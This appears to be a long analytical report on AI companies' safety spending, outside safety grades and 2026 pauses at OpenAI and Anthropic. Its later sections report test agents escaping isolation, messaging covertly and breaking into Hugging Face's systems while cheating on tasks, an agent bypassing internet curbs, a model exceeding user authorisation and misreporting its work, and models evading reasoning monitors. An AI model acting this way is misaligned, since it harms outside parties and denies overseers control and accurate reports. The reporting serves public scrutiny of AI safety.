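Published research is easier to count than spending. Twenty-five experts, including Bengio and Hinton, published a paper in *Science* in May 2024, and SciTechDaily reports their estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities. It may overstate or understate the share of companies' research that concerns safety, because they keep commercially valuable research secret and also do safety work that they never write up. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough.

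### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock offering is therefore a more reliable kind of source than a pledge. The prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

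*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers and, by the article's estimate, at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. This presumably includes computing for safety research, but the breakdown doesn't list it separately. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool for all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split.

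Anthropic's prospectus attaches a sum to one social risk, committing $200 million to work with governments on studying AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Economic disruption is mostly a near-term harm, so this figure is little evidence of how much the company spends on long-term risks.

The length of a company's risk warnings also doesn't show how much it spends on long-term risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that go public commonly list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves in court. Thezvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company selling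 shares has a motive to play down its safety spending, since investors may see it as money lost. The same motive could lead it to leave safety spending out of its accounts as a separate line, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the spending is small.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute has no budgets to compare, so it asks experts to judge what companies do. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer gave letter grades, and the institute averaged them. Four of the indicators concern existential safety, which covers how a company is preparing to keep control of far more capable systems.

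| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

All seven companies that scored above an F on current harms did worse on existential safety. This fits the argument that customers and courts mainly reward care about near-term harm. But the reviewers may also have set a harder test for existential safety. Nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, so even a company that tried hard might get a low grade. For instance, the reviewers doubted the value of research into detecting bad behaviour inside models, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

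Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers had to judge them on public material, so some of their low grades may reflect secrecy more than neglect. But Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F for existential safety, so secrecy cannot explain all the low grades.

The leading companies did slightly better than in the summer of 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rose by a third of a grade, while OpenAI rose from an F to a D-plus. The grades average only a few people's judgments, so a small rise is weak evidence of improvement, though OpenAI's larger gain is more convincing.

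A more basic objection is to the choice of graders. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its worries, such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. A panel that considered extinction far-fetched would probably have graded more generously.

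The reviewers' bias could explain why no company does well, but not so easily why Anthropic does better than xAI. Mistral has criticised the ranking, however, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, which lets customers build in the safety controls they need. Those controls may well prevent ordinary misuse, but they are not a plan for keeping control of a far more powerful system.

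The panel also observed that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. If they mean it, Mistral may be acting on their beliefs, though it does badly by the panel's standards. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use that defence, because their leaders have described the danger as grave.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. They also cannot be converted into an amount of spending, since a company with an F might need ten more researchers or a thousand.

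### A third of the research budget

The Science paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Russell, Krueger and Maharaj contributed to both the paper and the index, so the two are not independent judgments.

A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be about $2 billion for half a year, before salaries. The company might already spend close to that on long-term risks if training models to follow instructions counts, but it probably spends far less if only work on controlling future systems does. These are guesses, because there are no published figures.

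A fixed share is appealing because safety spending grows along with the research that creates the danger. But the experts did not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of risk, and the same rule would apply to a harmless technology and a deadly one. The proposal also includes ethical use, so a company could meet much of it through work on near-term harms. Nor does it limit how fast companies develop AI, since a company that doubled its whole budget would double its spending on capabilities too. In Gan's model, labs sped up when they gave more computing power to safety.

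### What it is worth to reduce the risk

An economist would start from the harm the spending prevents. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method US agencies use to judge safety rules for roads and air pollution. The agencies value each prevented death at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people give up for small reductions in their own risk, such as the higher pay of a dangerous job, not the price of a particular person's life.

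If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk that AI kills everyone would be worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones gets this result without counting any benefit to future generations.

The $100,000 is a ceiling, and it applies only if the spending removes the whole risk. Otherwise, the ceiling is $10 million multiplied by the probability of death and by the share of the risk that the spending removes.

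| Risk of death from AI | Spending removes all of it | Removes half | Removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The method is less reliable for the bottom row, because the $10 million figure comes from people's choices about small risks, and few people could pay several years' income to avoid a large one.

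A ceiling shows when a programme would be a waste, but not how much to spend. For that, Jones builds a model in which each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. In his central case the risk starts at 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left of it, and so on. If g is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

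1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^g).

Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. It is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% in almost all the others, so a small programme was hardly ever the best choice.

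These percentages do not match the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model's formula counts the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of all ten, which appears to explain the mismatch.

When costs and benefits are measured on the same basis, the first dollar spent in the central case returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The March 2025 draft therefore only weakly supports its main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

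But a modest change in the assumptions reverses the answer. The first dollar pays for itself if the initial risk is about 2.5% instead of 1%, or if early spending works two and a half times as well as assumed. At a risk of 10%, which Hubinger's estimate exceeds, it returns about $4. Jones also considers giving weight to one future generation, which he treats as tripling the benefit. That alone would raise the return in the central case to about $1.20.

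The assumption about effectiveness is especially doubtful because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. In the formula, the hundredth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first, but on a neglected problem, the first few hundred researchers would probably achieve far more per person than later ones.

The test is much easier to pass for a budget the size of a company's. A one-third rule would require Anthropic to spend $2 billion in half a year, or about $6 for each person in the United States. That spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by more than about six in ten million. Someone who puts the risk at several percent would have to think such research almost useless to reject the spending. Premise 5 is therefore fairly easy to defend if it means that another billion dollars would be well spent, but much harder to defend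 if it means that society should spend several percent of its income.

The calculation does not show who should pay, and under premise 3 companies have little reason to volunteer. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research. He also assumes that someone will develop the technology and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Delaying development might reduce the risk more cheaply, or people might die whom AI-designed medicines would have saved. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the exact right amount to spend.

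### What experts and researchers believe

How much spending would be enough depends heavily on the probability of disaster and on whether precautions work, so the beliefs of people who study AI matter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

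The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to lead to a catastrophic outcome over the next five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. The estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6% for racing between companies or states.

These percentages aren't comparable to the much lower 1% in Jones's central case, because they include disasters far smaller than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is about 0.012% of the world's population. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths would give an average person about a 0.0026% risk of dying, and removing that risk would be worth roughly $260 per person at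 the US value of a life. The experts may have had much larger disasters in mind, or purely financial ones. Their answers show that many of them expect serious trouble soon, but can't be used as estimates of the probability of extinction.

The study is more useful on whether precautions work. When the experts assumed that practical safeguards were in place, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. They evidently believed that feasible measures would remove a good part of the danger. These estimates, like the original percentages, are opinions rather than measurements, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

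The experts placed most responsibility for addressing the risks on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable. This matches premise 3.

Researchers inside the companies may see the danger more clearly than their employers' budgets suggest. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four others used to. The interviews covered AI that does AI research, which could lead each generation of systems to build a more capable one with less and less human involvement. Twenty researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

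The interviews partly contradict what Hinton said that same summer about researchers following their curiosity, because most of the people interviewed had clearly thought about where their field was heading. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies. If working at those companies simply taught people to ignore the danger, one would expect the reverse.

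The sample was far from typical, however. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found some through papers on self-improving AI and ten through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. People who already worried about the subject were more likely to be invited and perhaps more likely to accept. Krueger, a member of the interviewers' team, also sat on the panel that graded the companies. The interviews are good evidence that concerned researchers work at frontier developers, but not of how common they are.

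Outsiders may also find it harder to check what companies do about that concern. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. Almost all favoured rules requiring more transparency, but they were split over whether governments should set fixed limits on what AI may do.

A company whose staff worry about long-term risks may still not act cautiously. One participant, a start-up founder, told Field and colleagues that superintelligence is the main concern for many researchers, while the labs that employ them have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

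## What companies did when safety cost them time

Companies keep most of their safety budgets private, but they cannot easily hide a cancelled release or a rewritten policy, and these decisions can be used to test two of the premises. A documented delay, or a case where a company saved time by compromising safety, is enough to support Premise 2, that work on long-term risks slows companies down. Premise 4, that a developer would do more if the same limits bound its rivals, is harder to confirm because it is hypothetical. Critics inside the companies have often described speed taking priority over safety and left readers to infer that competitors were the reason.

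### Warnings from inside OpenAI

When Jan Leike left OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that it should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted OpenAI's troubles that month with the unity of six months earlier, when hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless the board rehired Altman.

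Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety standard for future releases, and that it was fine if this delayed those releases. Leike had seen how OpenAI divided its computing power, so he is a good witness to what his team went without. But he did not name a competitor, and a company with no rivals might also favour products that sell, so competition can only be inferred as the cause.

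The "right to warn" letter followed in June 2024. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid former staff to criticise them, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when internal channels fail.

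The signatories described motives and secrecy but did not identify a particular decision in which a company put speed ahead of safety. If they are right that only insiders can see such decisions and that contracts keep those insiders quiet, a shortage of public cases is a poor reason to think that few exist.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had days to assess new models, down from months, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of a later model, o3, got less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People close to the matter blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

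OpenAI answered that it had automated many tests and made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A shorter testing period can include just as much testing, since software can repeat in an afternoon what once took a person weeks. But automation works best for dangers that testers already know how to look for, and people needed two months to find the dangers in the GPT-4 example. In this case, the people involved anonymously named competition as the cause, but OpenAI did not accept their account.

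Days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

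The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge any such change. The clause supports premise 4 more directly than the resignations do, because OpenAI said in advance that its own level of care might depend on a rival's. The clause's existence does not show that OpenAI has ever used it.

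### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not describe a decision that had gone wrong or mention a competitor, so the letter does not show whether those pressures were commercial.

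About two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell short of the standard it had set for models that capable. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. In return, it promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

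Suppose Anthropic finds that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon, adequate safeguards are two months away, and a competitor is one month behind. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait for the safeguards, but the new one probably would not, because a one-month lead may not count as significant.

From October 2024, a footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to show that a particular rival was behaving dangerously, whereas version 3.0 requires only that a rival be close behind.

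Anthropic defended the change by pointing to its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others raced ahead. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology.

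Gan's race model only partly supports Kaplan. In the model, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the danger, though by much less than a rule for all labs would. Anthropic could reply that the model leaves out a leading lab's influence on regulators, which Anthropic would lose by falling behind.

This is the best-documented effect of competition in any of these cases, because the company itself cited its rivals as the reason for dropping a safety commitment. The rewrite removed a possible future delay, but it did not speed up any particular model at the time.

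Anthropic later did more than its new promise required. In November, it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model, although its lead was small. Zvi, the blogger who analysed its prospectus, noted that month that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capability and was three points behind on another.

### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence on the other side begins with a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging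 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of their behaviour to cheating, in which agents that could not solve their test problems looked for the answers elsewhere.

OpenAI had early signs in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the company restarted its tests after making repairs. Its security alerts uncovered the agents' activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

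OpenAI already had some protections that might have prevented the attack. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run the monitors on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

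Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI. METR (2026) investigated independently with Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but some of the relevant activity was missing. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

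OpenAI's public products had safeguards that its internal tests lacked, even though the tests encouraged models to practise hacking. This fits the argument that customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. But OpenAI says it left the tests unmonitored because it considered other work riskier, and it blames the slow response on poor escalation of warnings. Haste may have contributed, but this is an inference, since neither explanation involves a competitor.

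### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI held back four pieces of work between July and November.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | OpenAI isolated its systems better and monitored more of them |
| Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements |
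| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI repaired its systems and barred live internet access during training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Cancelled | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two main reasons for stopping reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

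OpenAI's account of its motives shifted somewhat. In July Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman also told TIME that the decision reflected "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's most powerful models, according to the newsletter The Deep View. These statements can all be true, because OpenAI cut off some work immediately after the attack and developed wider safeguards over the following weeks. But the company was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to present the safeguards as foresight rather than a reaction to the attack.

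OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), so it would spend that much in roughly one to three hours. The delays probably cost OpenAI much more than the computing power did.

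The new monitoring may delay OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If half of a lab's computing went to such work and the lab could not buy more, it would lose about 9% of its output, or nearly five weeks' work a year. The summer and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, and much of OpenAI's other work continued during them. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least for monitoring and containment.

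The summer restrictions ended in stages. By 1 September OpenAI had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and was preparing to release the model with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

To support the release, OpenAI cited tests based on the Hugging Face incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software that other organisations rely on. Both results may be right, because the two sets of tests covered different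 situations. A model's results on tests based on a past incident may be a poor guide to how it will behave in the next one.

Anthropic at first took a different position. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. By the end of the month Anthropic had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. These measures may have delayed its work, but it still released two new models, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November.

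### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was training without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The system was expected to stop the run automatically but did not, and employees were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Under the procedures OpenAI had announced in August, staff had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts.

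OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the model's training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly. Because the agent had done little damage, this is a better example of precaution than the summer pause.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A three-week delay matters for the agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which hold only if each firm quickly learns that another has sped up.

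Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few internet-connected services it had kept for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company said it had repaired the flaws. In a separate trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

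OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites, although some insiders had considered cutting the connection impractical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recalls that in September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained about the many people online who told him simply to disconnect the models. He said that training draws on many outside tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the systems involved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had said that fully separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

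OpenAI's solution is less drastic than the one Adler described. Anthropic had also acted two weeks earlier, when it began restricting its newest models' internet access. Both companies slowed their own research though no law or formal agreement required it. This counts against a strong version of premise 4, in which no developer will slow down unless its rivals have to. It does not show how much further either company would have gone under a common rule.

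### A cancelled model and its successor

OpenAI planned to include GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but cancelled the release on 28 September because the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had not made it stay reliably within its instructions.

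OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it did not lose its whole investment, but it gave up a flagship product for more than a month while a close rival was selling new products. The decision suggests that competition does not always override caution.

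By mid-November OpenAI had a replacement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new flagship partly by comparing it with Anthropic's models, reporting a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

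That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, so the new model may still be much better than the cancelled one. But the comparison suggests that the extra weeks only brought OpenAI back to roughly its earlier standard of alignment.

### Precaution or damage control

A company can pause for reasons that have little to do with long-term risks. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that "Safety is the product", because OpenAI cannot survive for long if its systems are unreliable. Few businesses would buy an agent that might break into another company's network. On this view, OpenAI behaved like a carmaker recalling cars with faulty brakes, and would have done so even if nobody there had thought about human extinction.

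OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. It had also lost several senior safety staff, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

These motives make the pauses weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders care about distant or lasting harm, but they also weaken the claim that commercial pressure always favours speed. OpenAI's conduct fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that self-interested firms hold back when racing is dangerous enough. It fits less well with the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind, because OpenAI paused when Altman admitted it had fallen behind in some of its research. OpenAI was also behind in annualised revenue,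 with about $40 billion against more than $65 billion for Anthropic.

Damage seems to have prompted the summer pause, since OpenAI had warning signs in May but changed course only after its agents had attacked another company. Yet parts of the response went beyond repairing that damage. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, and the rule requiring safeguards at the Critical level was already more than a year old. The September pause followed a breach that did little harm, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. OpenAI had become quicker to act on warning signs, but it took a serious accident to cause that change.

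Whether the pauses reduced long-term risks depends on what OpenAI did with the time. Better containment protects against a loss of control today, but a far more capable system might get around the same barriers. Alignment work is more likely to help later, and OpenAI says it moved staff and computing power into it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full "safety case", the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. By 18 November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slowed its releases.

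OpenAI resumed training when it judged its systems secure enough, although it had not solved the alignment problems its chief scientist had described. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this approach in August. She argued that pacing should give labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and need not mean a fixed delay. The result then depends on who sets the standards. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a lab to verify that its models are aligned.

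OpenAI has not shown comparable restraint over AI that automates AI research, which most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed considered one of the gravest risks. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI increased its monitoring and ran additional alignment checks, and its framework does not require a halt at that level. But in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Those monitors are among the main safeguards OpenAI expanded during the pauses.

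## The case that companies exaggerate long-term risks

Some critics complain that AI companies and their staff talk too much about catastrophe. Richard Seymour opens Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) by arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really demanding investment in their own work, and that the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. Other critics argue that AI could not cause such a catastrophe, or that warnings lead to rules only large companies can afford.

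These objections need different evidence. If AI cannot cause a lasting disaster, premise 5 is false, because nobody can do too little about a risk that doesn't exist. The other objections concern the companies' motives or the warnings' effects on other causes. A self-interested warning can still be true, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about house fires.

### Whether AI could cause the disaster

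In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build anything capable of wiping out humanity. He wrote it in September 2026, a day after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that AI would have to be superintelligent to cause extinction, and that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks larger language models won't be enough. In his view, the companies assume that their models will reach superintelligence by learning to improve themselves, an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

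Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that artificial general intelligence may already exist. But he told the writer Yascha Mounk that AI systems have no independent goals, and he compared the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. He did not call extinction impossible, but he blamed films and science fiction for making it seem likely.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more moderate version of this argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also expect people to keep control of AI with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

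Newport's premise about self-improvement looks weaker than it did in September. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tests almost twice as fast as a year before, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The acceleration came from models getting better at helping Anthropic improve its models, and more computing power for training could not explain it.

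This is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but not that the process can run without people or end in superintelligence. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, and AI can speed up only the other half, research would go only twice as fast even if AI did its half instantly. Research could therefore double in speed and then get little faster.

A reader who replied to Newport cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best models scored below 2% on it early in 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Progress that fast makes it riskier to predict what language models will never do, though solving puzzles is far from outperforming people at nearly everything.

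Jerry Kaplan's argument depends more on how one reads the Hugging Face incident. He points out that the thousand or so agents were copies of a single program that OpenAI ran in parallel with its usual safety controls switched off. He calls the incident a failure of the test environment and describes it as "incompetence and negligence". This usefully corrects accounts of machines plotting together to escape. But people can lose control of systems that have no independent goals, and copies of one program may be more dangerous in this respect because they are likely to share the same faults.

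The poor design of one test also cannot explain how an agent got past OpenAI's restrictions on 20 September, after the company had tightened its isolation. If negligence caused the July attack, the attack is still evidence about how carefully a frontier developer works.

The incident is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents did their damage during internal testing, before any customer had adopted the models, so slow adoption does not protect against harm that begins inside a lab. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and recovered, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that ordinary security measures can contain such failures.

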